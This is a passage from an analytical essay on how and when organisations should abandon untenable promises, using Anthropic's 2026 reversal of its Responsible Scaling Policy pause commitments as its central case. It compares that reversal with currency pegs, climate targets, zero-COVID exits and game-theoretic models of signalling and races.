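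When a company abandons an ambitious safety goal, it can lose both the undeserved trust it gained by overpromising and some further trust as a penalty. Suppose people's trust in the company, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 70 while it kept the promise and fell to 45 after it reversed. If trust would have been 60 had the company promised something modest from the start, then 10 of the 25 points it lost were undeserved and the other 15 are a penalty. People may be punishing the original exaggeration, the change of course, or both.

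A company deciding when to reverse should consider only the loss of trust that depends on timing. If the promise was always untenable, the company will lose some trust for having overpromised whenever the truth comes out. Suppose an early reversal lowers trust from 70 to 45, and reversing nine months later would have lowered it to 35. The early reversal then preserves 10 points of trust, even though trust still falls by 25.

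### Telling people before someone else does

Lawyers often reveal the worst fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic known as stealing thunder. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested it in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), with 257 students judging a criminal case and 148 a civil one. Some students never heard the damaging fact, some heard it from the opposing lawyer, and some heard it from the lawyer whose side it hurt. In both cases, the fact did less damage when that side's own lawyer revealed it than when the opposing lawyer did, apparently because jurors found the lawyer who volunteered it more credible.

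Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams found in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003) that the benefit of disclosing damaging information first vanished when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used this tactic on them. An organisation that announces its own reversal can't expect much credit from people who think it is managing the news. Critics of AI companies are quick to make that accusation, and other critics read it.

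The studies of stealing thunder show that an organisation does better to disclose a damaging fact itself than to let an opponent do so, but they don't settle whether it should disclose a fact that might otherwise never come out.

### When companies miss their climate targets

The public often never learns whether a company met its target. In *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (2025), Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu followed 1,041 companies whose targets for cutting emissions ended in 2020. They found that 633 met their targets, 88 missed them, and the other 320 stopped reporting on theirs.

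The researchers found media coverage of only three of the 88 failures. They found no significant change in share prices, the tone of media coverage, the companies' environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. When the companies first announced the targets, though, their ratings and the tone of their coverage had improved. Companies in this study therefore gained from promising and lost little or nothing measurable by failing, which gives companies an incentive to overpromise.

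These results seem to contradict Tomz's, but he told his respondents about the threat and the retreat within a few sentences of each other, so they could not miss the reversal. A newspaper reader would have had to remember a target from years earlier and look up the outcome. Historical research is consistent with the climate study. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real American crises in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) and found little sign that leaders were punished for inconsistency as such. Leaders avoided making threats they could not back out of, and the public cared more about whether the policy was good.

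The studies suggest that people will punish a reversal if they notice it, but that they often don't notice. This gives organisations an incentive to hide their failures. Suppose an organisation would lose half as much credibility by announcing its failure as it would if others exposed it. If it cares only about its reputation, it should still keep quiet whenever the chance of exposure is below a half. For the companies that missed their emissions targets, the chance of press coverage was about 3 per cent.

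An organisation that silently abandons a goal suffers little itself, because the harm falls on the people who still rely on that goal. Anthropic probably could not have stayed silent without being noticed, because too many people were watching and some had bet on the outcome. A less prominent company's goal could well vanish as the 320 targets did, and laws requiring companies to report on their safety goals would do more to prevent that than anybody's sense of honour.

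### The first reactions to Anthropic's reversal

Most of the mainstream press reported that Anthropic was walking back its core safety promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said he did not think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". That was hard to defend because Karnofsky was calling the loss of the implied commitments the biggest change in the new policy.

The more careful critics objected more to the history behind the decision than to the decision itself. Habryka thought the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and was glad to see it go. But he also thought Anthropic should never have published it, and that people should hold the company to account for breaking its promises even when breaking them was right. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, which he considered more honest than quietly breaking them later.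 He still thought the company had to face consequences for breaking them, and that the change would make people less willing to trust it or coordinate with it.

Some of the loss of credibility was immediate. Kaplan said Anthropic was "committed" to doing at least as well as its competitors on catastrophic risk if they were all transparently doing the right thing, and Thomas used the same word for the new reporting rules. Habryka and Mowshowitz told them to stop using it and proposed "intending" instead. Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", which Mowshowitz also rejected. Anthropic had made a new and fairly concrete undertaking, but some of the people who followed the company most closely would no longer accept it as a commitment.

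Williams and Freund moved in the other direction, from a "rather negative" first reaction to a more positive view. They reacted negatively mainly because they thought the company had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. After studying the new policy more closely, they valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, and concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow in practice. They also say they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. Their s in the formula was already small, so they had little trust to lose and could judge the new policy on its contents.

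They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used its escape clause, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the third option, which was to drop the commitment openly and replace it. They add that some people have lost trust in Anthropic, and that winning them back will depend on whether it follows through this time.

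Outside raters did not mark Anthropic down relative to its rivals. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, ranked it first of nine companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. But its grade was a C+, and no company got an A in any category.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of nine complaints against the company, and the fifth was the new RSP. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Amodei also listed things Anthropic had done for safety that hurt its business, such as supporting a California AI law when regulation was unpopular and putting strict biological filters on its models. This is a sensible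 way to answer a charge of bad faith, because a company can show what it has given up even when people doubt its word.

On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers. They also say it used "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organisers meant the February change, specifically the loss of the unilateral commitments to pause.

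"Quietly" doesn't fairly describe the February reversal. Anthropic announced it, published its reasons, and let Karnofsky answer pages of hostile questions. The word better describes some earlier changes, such as when the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first applied it. An organisation evidently can't rely on critics to remember that its reversal was orderly.

The statement is also weak evidence of how much trust the reversal itself destroyed. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, but also people who had campaigned for years to halt AI development and at least one prominent advocate of building it as fast as possible. The campaigners already had little trust in Anthropic, and the advocate of speed presumably never wanted it to pause. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute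 that had ranked Anthropic above all its rivals, also signed, but he may still think Anthropic is better than the others.

The signatories all complain that Anthropic trades on a reputation for safety. They say that its rivals are racing too, but single it out because it alone "portrays itself as an AI safety company". Anthropic drew this criticism mostly because it had overpromised. A company that had never claimed to be different would not have faced this particular statement, however fast it was racing. The reversal gave the critics good evidence, but they object to the gap between what Anthropic said about itself and what it did, and keeping the old commitment on paper until November would have widened that gap.

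The dispute had become personal for some former allies. Nolan describes a protest by more than 100 people outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the share sale. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety, spoke there. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". The protesters demanded a ban on self-improving AI, however, and neither the protest nor Adler's remark shows that people would have stayed loyal if the RSP had kept its old wording.

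Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced the delay to its next model, which put back pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

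Mowshowitz wrote in April that if Anthropic paused for an extended period, at a real cost to itself, he would say publicly that he had been wrong about it. A six-week pause is modest by that standard, and its cost is hard to judge because Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the news. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. His main objections were about strategy. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and doubts that a slowdown in one country would be long enough.

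Amodei's remark that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI is the closest thing to a new commitment. He doesn't say what evidence would persuade him or who would check it. In 2023 many readers would have taken it as a promise, but after February they have good reason to treat it as a statement of his current intentions.

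## A reversal forced by a crisis

An organisation that keeps a doubtful goal assumes it can drop the goal later on tolerable terms. In a forced reversal it can't, and managers have to give up the goal within days or hours.

On 16 September 1992, the British government abandoned its promise to keep the pound within a set range against other European currencies. Six days earlier, the prime minister, John Major, had called devaluation "a betrayal of our future". On the 16th, traders sold pounds faster than the Bank of England could buy them. The Treasury raised interest rates from 10 to 12 per cent, then announced a further rise to 15 per cent for the next day. That evening the chancellor, Norman Lamont, told reporters outside the Treasury that Britain was leaving the exchange-rate system.

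Lamont had no time to argue for the change. Ministers had no replacement policy ready and took three weeks to adopt an inflation target. They got no credit for changing their minds, because they had spent the whole day trying to keep the old policy. Companies that had planned around the fixed rate learned of the change at the same time as everyone else.

Interest rates were down to 6 per cent by the following January, the economy recovered, and Britain still has an inflation target. But the Conservatives lost their reputation for managing the economy and took many years to regain it.

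A company that drops a safety goal under pressure is likely to look even worse. It gives up the protection just as its product becomes dangerous enough to need it and keeping the goal becomes expensive. People suspected Anthropic's motives even in February, when no model was that dangerous yet. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

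In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky predicts that a company that made such a commitment only to look good would abandon it once it clearly began to constrain the company. He expects the public to find the commitment unreasonable at that point, so safety advocates in general would lose credibility. Companies might then call the whole policy ridiculous and discard even its useful parts. If he is right, a late reversal can also undermine goals that other organisations could have met.

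### How a doomed currency peg ends

Economists have studied forced reversals most closely in fixed exchange rates. A government that pegs its currency promises to exchange it for a foreign one at a set rate, and its central bank holds foreign currency reserves to do so. Paul Krugman explained in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979) how the promise ends if the government also prints money to cover a deficit. Robert Flood and Peter Garber worked out when this happens in *Collapsing Exchange-Rate Regimes* (1984).

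Suppose a country pegs its peso at one to the dollar, and its people want to hold 100 billion pesos. The central bank has issued 60 billion of them in exchange for dollars, which it holds as reserves, and lent the other 40 billion to the government. Each year the government borrows another 5 billion newly printed pesos. People don't want to hold more pesos, so they exchange the extra 5 billion for dollars, and the reserves shrink by $5 billion a year. At that rate the reserves would last 12 years.

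In fact the reserves last eight years. Once the peg ends, pesos will lose value every year, so people will want to hold only 80 billion of them. After eight years the bank has lent the government 80 billion pesos and has 20 billion dollars left. That day people exchange the 20 billion pesos they no longer want for the remaining dollars.

Savers can't do better by running on another date. If they all waited until the ninth year, 85 billion pesos would remain after the run, more than people wanted to hold, and the peso would immediately lose about 6 per cent of its value. Anyone who had bought dollars the day before would make a profit, so savers would try to buy dollars before the others. If they ran in the seventh year, too few pesos would remain, the peso would rise, and they would lose money.

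On the day before the run, the bank still has enough dollars to last four years at the usual rate of loss. The run can start without any bad news, because everyone has known for years that the peg was doomed. Managers who use a goal's present rate of decline to estimate how long it can last may therefore expect far more time than they will get.

### When a central bank should leave

Krugman, Flood and Garber assumed that the central bank would defend a fixed exchange rate until its reserves ran out. In *When Is It Optimal to Abandon a Fixed Exchange Rate?* (2006; final version 2008), Rebelo and Vegh asked when the bank should give it up.

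In their model, a small country can borrow and lend abroad at a constant interest rate, and its people need cash to buy goods. The peg is sound until the government unexpectedly takes on new spending that it can pay for only by printing money. After that, the peg must eventually end. The central bank picks the end date that is best for households and sticks to it, and everyone knows the date in advance.

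If leaving the peg costs nothing, the central bank should leave at once, however large its reserves. The new spending uses up the same resources no matter when the peg ends. But the later the government starts to print money, the more it has to print, and the higher inflation is from then on. Households respond by consuming more while the peg lasts and less afterwards, and this unevenness makes them worse off. The lost reserves don't affect the result, because the dollars go to the country's own households.

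In practice leaving often costs something. Output may fall, or the government may have to rescue banks. The central bank then has a reason to delay, because it can put off that cost and save the interest on it. If it delays at all, the best date is the one at which

rX / c₂ = (c₁/c₂ − 1) − ln(c₁/c₂)

- r is the interest rate.
- X is the cost of leaving.
- c₁ is what households consume in a year while the peg lasts.
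- c₂ is what they consume in a year afterwards.

The left side is what households gain if the bank waits a little longer, and the right side is what they lose because their consumption becomes less even.

The larger the shock (the new spending), the sooner the bank should leave. If the interest rate is 4 per cent and the exit cost is 8 per cent of a year's consumption, the bank should wait about 16 years when the new spending is 4 per cent of consumption each year, about 6 years when it is 6 per cent, and not at all when it is 8 per cent. Each year of waiting saves the same interest in all three cases, but a larger shock means more inflation later, so delay does more harm.

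Rebelo and Vegh also let the exit cost change over time. If it grows at least as fast as the interest rate, the bank should leave at once, whatever the size of the shock. The exit condition for safety goals works the same way, because the term (r − x)X is zero or negative when the credibility cost grows that fast. If companies use the delay to prepare, the exit cost may instead shrink, which gives the bank more reason to wait.

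The historical record is consistent with the idea that central banks choose when to abandon a currency peg. Rebelo and Vegh collected 51 cases in which a government abandoned one. In 38 of them, the central bank had lost less than 40 per cent of its reserves over the previous year, and in 12 of those it had lost none. But a government can come under irresistible pressure without running out of foreign currency. Britain could have borrowed more in 1992, but gave up its peg because it would not impose the high interest rates needed to defend it on an economy in recession.

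The model's results are also less one-sided than its headline suggests. Rebelo and Vegh applied it to the 37 cases where they had found a rise in government spending. Immediate exit was best in 59 per cent of these cases if leaving cost 1 per cent of output, 27 per cent if it cost 3 per cent, and 8 per cent if it cost 8 per cent. They conclude that immediate exit should be at least as common as delay, but this holds only at the lowest of these costs. If exit costs more, a government should usually wait for a while.

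### If a rescue may still arrive

The last version of the model has no exit cost but adds a chance of rescue. In every period while the peg lasts, the government might cut its spending or a foreign lender might pay for it. Leaving the peg ends that chance, so the bank loses the option value of waiting. It should still leave at once if the shock is large enough. The more likely a rescue is, the larger the shock must be to justify leaving at once.

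The country should hold on for a surprisingly long time. With an interest rate of 4 per cent, even a 1 per cent chance of rescue each year justifies holding on unless the new spending exceeds about a third of everything the country consumes. This is because a short delay does little harm in this model, while a rescue would spare the country the whole bill. But the unpaid bills accumulate interest, so a later rescue has to be bigger, and eventually waiting stops being worthwhile.

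Two assumptions behind this result don't fit Anthropic's case well, which weakens it as an argument for keeping the commitment. In the model, the peg does no harm while it lasts, except by building up later inflation, whereas Karnofsky says the old policy was distorting Anthropic's work every day. Abandoning the peg also ends all hope of rescue in the model, but Anthropic kept working on the safeguards after it dropped its promise, and governments can still regulate.

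### Where a safety goal differs from a peg

Nobody can make money by attacking a safety goal the way traders can by attacking a currency. Habryka told people for years that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security standard before it had to meet it. A trader that sure a currency would fall would have sold it, which would have hastened the devaluation. Habryka could only argue, and the standard stayed in place until Anthropic decided to change it. A safety goal is therefore more likely to be abandoned because of an outside event, such as an accident or a model that crosses a threshold, and no one can calculate when that will happen.

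The model also assumes that everyone knows when the peg will end, so nobody in it plans around a false belief. Legislators and employees who rely on a safety goal often don't know how doubtful it has become, which makes the case for an early announcement stronger than it is for a peg.

However, the central bank in the model cares only about the country's households, while a company has interests of its own and will want to abandon its goal sooner than the public would like. The peg is also certain to fail without a rescue, whereas a company may only suspect that its goal is infeasible. So Rebelo and Vegh's work doesn't show that a company should drop a goal as soon as it has doubts. Their comparison between the losses a delay avoids now and those it adds later applies best to a company's decision.

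### When a hint of retreat would start a run

Some promises can't end gradually, because people who expect the end will act on it and make it worse. In September 2011, the Swiss National Bank promised to stop the euro from falling below 1.20 francs, because an expensive franc hurt Swiss exporters. It kept the promise by printing francs to buy euros and other currencies. A central bank can't run out of its own money, but by the end of 2014 the Swiss bank's foreign holdings were worth about three-quarters of Switzerland's annual output.

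On 12 January 2015 the bank's vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said on television that the floor had to remain a cornerstone of Swiss monetary policy. Three days later the bank abolished it without warning. Within minutes the euro fell to about 0.85 francs before recovering to around 1.00. Swiss shares lost almost 9 per cent that day, and the currency broker Alpari UK became insolvent.

Thomas Jordan, the chairman, said such an exit had to take the markets by surprise. If Danthine had hinted at it, traders would have rushed to buy francs at the old price, and the bank would have had to sell them as many as they wanted. For every 100 billion francs it spent on euros at 1.20, it would have lost about 17 billion when the euro fell to 1.00.

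The Swiss exit was partly orderly and partly forced. The bank chose the date and gave its reasons the same day. It acted a week before the European Central Bank announced a huge programme of bond purchases that would have made the floor harder to defend. But the Swiss bank was already spending heavily to hold the floor, and it couldn't warn the people who relied on it. Switzerland avoided a recession, though the bank lost about 50 billion francs in the first half of 2015, mostly on foreign currency it already held. The exit also gave anyone who had believed Danthine a reason to doubt the bank's next assurance.

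Even a currency peg can end gradually if the government starts early enough. Poland fixed its currency to the dollar in 1990, and the next year began to lower the rate in small steps announced in advance. In 1995, when money was flowing into the country, it let the currency move up to 7 per cent either side of the official rate. By 1999 it allowed 15 per cent, and little happened when it gave up the official rate in April 2000. Investors had no reason to pull their money out, since the currency was under no pressure when the loosening began.

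An organisation has a good argument for keeping a planned reversal secret if people could gain by acting on a hint of it and would make the reversal more damaging by doing so. For instance, a company that announced when it would switch off a filter for dangerous requests would be telling attackers when to come. This argument doesn't apply to Anthropic's commitment to pause. If the company had said in early 2025 that it was reconsidering, some employees might have left and some rivals might have relaxed, but they would have done so over weeks or months, leaving Anthropic time to respond.

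### Two exits from zero-COVID

New Zealand and China both tried to stop COVID-19 from spreading at all, and both eventually gave up. New Zealand had largely prepared a replacement policy by then, while China dropped its policy within a few weeks, at the start of winter.

New Zealand locked down in August 2021 over a single case of the Delta variant. Seven weeks later, the outbreak in Auckland was still going. On 4 October the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, said that returning to zero cases was "incredibly difficult" and that vaccines now allowed a different approach. Her government relaxed Auckland's restrictions in stages, and on 22 October it published a new system of red, orange and green settings, to begin once enough people were vaccinated. The system took effect on 3 December. The Omicron variant did not spread widely until February 2022, and the border stayed largely closed until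 the end of that month.

China kept its policy for 14 months after Ardern's announcement. In November 2022 it relaxed some rules. Later that month, after a fire killed ten people in the locked-down city of Ürümqi, people in many cities protested against the restrictions. On 29 November health officials announced a campaign to vaccinate more elderly people. On 7 December the government dropped most compulsory testing and let people with mild infections isolate at home. Few of the people the campaign persuaded could have gained much protection in those eight days, and pharmacies soon ran short of fever medicine.

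| | New Zealand | China |
|---|---|---|
| Announced the change | 4 October 2021 | 7 December 2022 |
| Vaccination at that point | Just under half of people aged 12 and over had two doses | About 90% of the population had two doses, but only 66% of people over 80, and 40% of that group had a booster |
| Vaccination later | 90% of people aged 12 and over had two doses by mid-December 2021 | The main wave had passed by late January 2023 |
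| Deaths | Roughly 2,300 from COVID-19 by the end of 2022, or 450 per million people | An estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, or 1,300 per million people |

The Chinese figure comes from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (2023), by Hong Xiao, Zhen Wang and colleagues. They used obituaries from three universities and internet searches to estimate how many more people than usual aged 30 and over died in December 2022 and January 2023. University staff are not typical of the country, and the plausible range is 0.7 to 4.4 million deaths. The lower end is about 500 deaths per million people, not far above New Zealand's figure. China's government reported only about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. The two columns are also not directly comparable, because New Zealand counted deaths that doctors attributed to the virus rather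 than deaths above the usual number.

The two countries differed in more than timing. New Zealand used the Pfizer vaccine, while nearly everyone in China had received inactivated-virus vaccines, which protected less well against infection. New Zealand, a small island country that could keep its border closed, relaxed its rules going into summer. China relaxed its rules going into winter and had far fewer intensive care beds for its size. Omicron was also so infectious that China might have lost control whatever it did.

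Ardern's reversal was not entirely voluntary either, since the lockdown had already failed to stop Delta. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much the protests mattered compared with the spread of the virus or the damage to the economy. The comparison can't show how many deaths an earlier exit would have prevented.

China's case suggests that delay helps only if the organisation uses the time. By late 2022 China could have learned from every other country's exit from COVID restrictions. It had also seen an Omicron wave kill about 9,000 people in nearby Hong Kong that spring, most of them elderly and many unvaccinated. Yet China's local governments kept spending huge sums on mass testing.

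It is hard to plan for dropping a goal while leaders insist that it will stand. In the summer of 2021 Zhang Wenhong, a leading infectious disease doctor in Shanghai, suggested that China would have to learn to live with COVID-19. A former health minister attacked the idea in a state newspaper, and Zhang received heavy abuse online. Officials who saw this had little reason to propose an exit plan. A company can create the same problem if its staff think that preparing for failure looks disloyal.

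### Anthropic's last possible moment

In February, Karnofsky warned that the last possible moment to change Anthropic's policy "could be relatively soon". The company's documents for its stock-market listing suggest he was right.

Anthropic (2026) filed for the listing on 26 October. Zinner, comparing three versions of the filing, reports that Anthropic at first warned investors it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. On 2 November it added that it had missed such an acceleration in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research. On 10 November it declared that it had met the threshold and removed a line stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

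The declaration reached a wider audience on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading. According to Techkoll's Swedish summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP. The newspaper's headline said the company's advances had set off new safety fears on the eve of the listing.

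METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by that date, less than five months after the February reversal. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

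These details weaken the case for waiting until the last possible moment, because a company can only do that if it can tell when the moment is approaching. Experts with access to Anthropic's private data couldn't agree whether that moment had passed in July, and the company admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration. The original warning in the prospectus is weak evidence, since companies tend to fill prospectuses with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits. The later addition is stronger evidence because it describes something that had already happened.

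Suppose Anthropic had kept its old commitment until November, and the old policy's thresholds had been met at about the same time as the new policy's. It could then have paused just before its stock market listing or dropped the commitment during it. American securities rules limit what a company can say publicly while selling shares, so Anthropic could hardly have published a long, candid essay like Karnofsky's and answered critics at length. Nolan reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, spoke at the Nasdaq about the company's "safety-first" culture hours before its first day of trading, which valued it at about $1.76 trillion. Few listeners would have believed her if the company had dropped its central safety promise the week before.

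The company might also have delayed the declaration for a few weeks, since a pause was at stake and the declaration rested on a forecast. But American law makes companies liable for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, so the company's lawyers might have insisted on disclosure.

People who wanted to keep the commitment can argue that November was exactly the kind of moment it was for. A binding promise would have made Anthropic either stop or explain itself to investors just as its own research was speeding up. An early reversal avoids a crisis partly because the company no longer has to face that choice.

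Anthropic also didn't finish a substitute in the time it gained. By November it had published its Roadmap and two rounds of Risk Reports, but those deal mainly with safeguards and disclosure. The old commitment had also limited how far development could go without safeguards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October the company planned a policy framework on the speed of AI development, due by mid-January. That deadline is almost 11 months after it removed the commitment to pause and two months after it declared the threshold met.

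### A crowded week in February

Anthropic reversed early, but its reversal coincided with a dispute with the Pentagon. On 24 February, the day version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Several news outlets reported the policy change and the dispute together, and a reader could easily have concluded that the company had loosened its policy to please the Pentagon.

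Little evidence supports that reading. Karnofsky had been pressing for the revision for a year, the new policy did not give the Pentagon what it wanted, and Amodei refused its demand on 26 February. But a company loses some of the benefit of explaining itself early when it also has to explain why its reversal has nothing to do with the day's main story.

Waiting for the dispute to pass would not have helped. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. In March Anthropic went to court. If Anthropic had delayed the new policy by a week, it would have published the policy during that fight, when customers and investors were already asking whether the company would survive unharmed.

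## What a reversal tells competitors and regulators

Anthropic's rivals and regulators heard about the February reversal at the same time. Rivals had to decide how careful to be with their own models, while regulators had to decide whether to keep relying on companies' promises. Neither could see inside Anthropic, so they had to judge from what the company said and did.

### Signals and cheap talk

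Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an action can reveal something nobody can observe directly. In his example, some workers produce 1 for an employer and others produce 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't make them more productive, but a year of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers only 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 18 months of education and 1 to everyone else, the less productive workers don't study, because they would spend 1.5 to gain 1. The more productive workers do study, because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain, so employers can use education to tell the two groups apart.

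A signal, in this sense, is an act that changes what people believe because it is harder for some kinds of sender than for others. Difficulty alone isn't enough, because if a year of education cost everyone 0.5, everyone would study and employers would learn nothing.

Most announcements are easy to make, whether they are true or false. Economists call this cheap talk, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, works out how much a listener can learn from it. Suppose the difficulty of a safety goal is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only the company knows it. The regulator wants to be exactly as lenient as the difficulty warrants, while the company always wants 0.1 more leniency. The company can't credibly report the exact figure, because it would always add a little.

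The company can credibly tell the regulator only whether the difficulty is below or above 0.3. The regulator then assumes the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the difficulty is exactly 0.3, the company wants the regulator to assume 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it does best by telling the truth on either side of 0.3. If the company wanted 0.25 or more in extra leniency, the regulator could learn nothing from it.

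A regulator should therefore treat a company's claim that a goal is infeasible as a rough indication at most. An admission that hurts the company is easier to believe. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a second listener can keep a speaker honest. A company about to sell shares would like to tell regulators that it needs help and investors that everything is under control. If it has to tell both the same thing in public, it gains less by exaggerating in either direction.

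### What rivals learn from the timing

Even a careless company could reverse early without losing much, so rivals mainly learn from an early reversal that the company making it no longer plans to stop automatically at a certain threshold. This is new information only to those who thought the company would have stopped.

A late reversal also shows competitors and regulators what the company does when the goal constrains it, and how the public reacts. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky doubts that keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to invoke its escape clause would cause the productive public alarm some people imagine. He expects that nobody would do anything, because the evidence of danger would still be ambiguous, and that other developers would learn they could scrap their own commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

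The company could instead keep its goal and then pause, which would be a costly signal that it keeps its word. An early reversal gives up the chance to send that signal. But a company can also pause without having promised to, and rivals may learn more from that about what its leaders believe, because they can't attribute the pause to a wish to avoid the embarrassment of breaking a promise.

### Two games

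Whether the news makes a rival less careful depends on what the rival wants. Suppose the company and one rival each choose between holding back and racing. The table shows how good each outcome is for the rival in two games. The company's payoffs follow the same pattern.

| Rival's choice | If the company holds back | If the company races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 5 | 2 |
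| Assurance game: hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 2 |

The games differ in one number, the rival's payoff from racing while the company holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 5, so the rival does better by racing whatever the company does, although both would prefer 4 each to 2 each. In the assurance game it is 3, so the rival would rather hold back as long as the company does. If p is the probability the rival gives to the company holding back, it will hold back too when

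4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means when p is above two-thirds.

Suppose the company's reversal lowers p from 80 to 50 per cent. In the assurance game, the rival's value from holding back falls from 3.2 to 2.0 and its value from racing falls from 2.8 to 2.5, so it switches to racing. The rival would already have been racing in the prisoner's dilemma, or in the assurance game if it had put p at only 30 per cent. The reversal therefore does harm mainly where rivals want to hold back together and had believed the promise. By February few close observers of Anthropic still believed the promise, though its competitors' private views are unknown.

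Rivals who meet repeatedly can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, if each holds back until the other races and then races in every later round. A company that races first gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. If w is the chance of another round, holding back is better when 2w/(1 − w) is more than 1, which means w is above one-third. Withdrawing a promise can do harm in this case too, because restraint depends on what each company expects of the other. A company that thinks the next model may settle the race permanently will estimate a low w and race regardless.

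Karnofsky thinks neither game describes the industry. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see any unilateral pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". In both games above, the rival prefers a joint pause to a joint race. These companies may not, in which case no promise of restraint would persuade them to pause. He expects a pause would motivate such rivals and help them raise money and recruit.

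If Karnofsky is right, a credible promise to pause could make the race worse. Suppose a rival has a 10 per cent chance of catching up if the leader keeps going, and a 40 per cent chance if the leader stops at a publicly known threshold. The promise quadruples the rival's chance of catching up, which gives it more reason to invest. Withdrawing the promise removes that incentive. But Karnofsky names no companies and gives no evidence about their intentions, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic's rivals would respond this way.

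He also argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw, and that others are likelier to accept a legally enforced slowdown if they don't expect to win without one. A company that stops alone may lose the lead that made its offer worth taking. Any ambitious company would like to believe this argument for staying ahead, but that doesn't make it false.

### The first company to withdraw

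Critics asked Karnofsky whether Anthropic was starting a race to the bottom by being the first to openly give up its ambition. A second company can cite the first as precedent, and a third can cite both, so each faces milder consequences for withdrawing than the one before.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one will riot alone, another will riot if one person already has, another if two have, and so on, so everybody ends up rioting. If the person who needed one predecessor needs two instead, the riot stops with the first rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, and an observer could not have told beforehand which would riot. Similarly, nobody can predict how many companies will follow the first to drop a safety goal without knowing how close the next company was to dropping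 its own. Anthropic's example may also count for more than most, since a rival can say that even Anthropic found the goal impractical.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic does not declare in the new policy that it will go ahead whatever the risk. He would not want the company to build high-risk systems while an industry-wide pause, voluntary or not, looked possible. He also believes no leading company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this, so he sees little harm in companies admitting it. If that belief is wrong, and at least one rival would have paused under its own policy provided others did too, Anthropic's admission might have prevented a pause.

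Amodei's account of the "race to the top", his name for Anthropic's strategy of influencing its competitors, gives the critics some support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became much more interested in a practice after a few candidates mentioned it. If rivals copy safety practices because they attract staff, they can also notice when Anthropic drops one and keeps recruiting.

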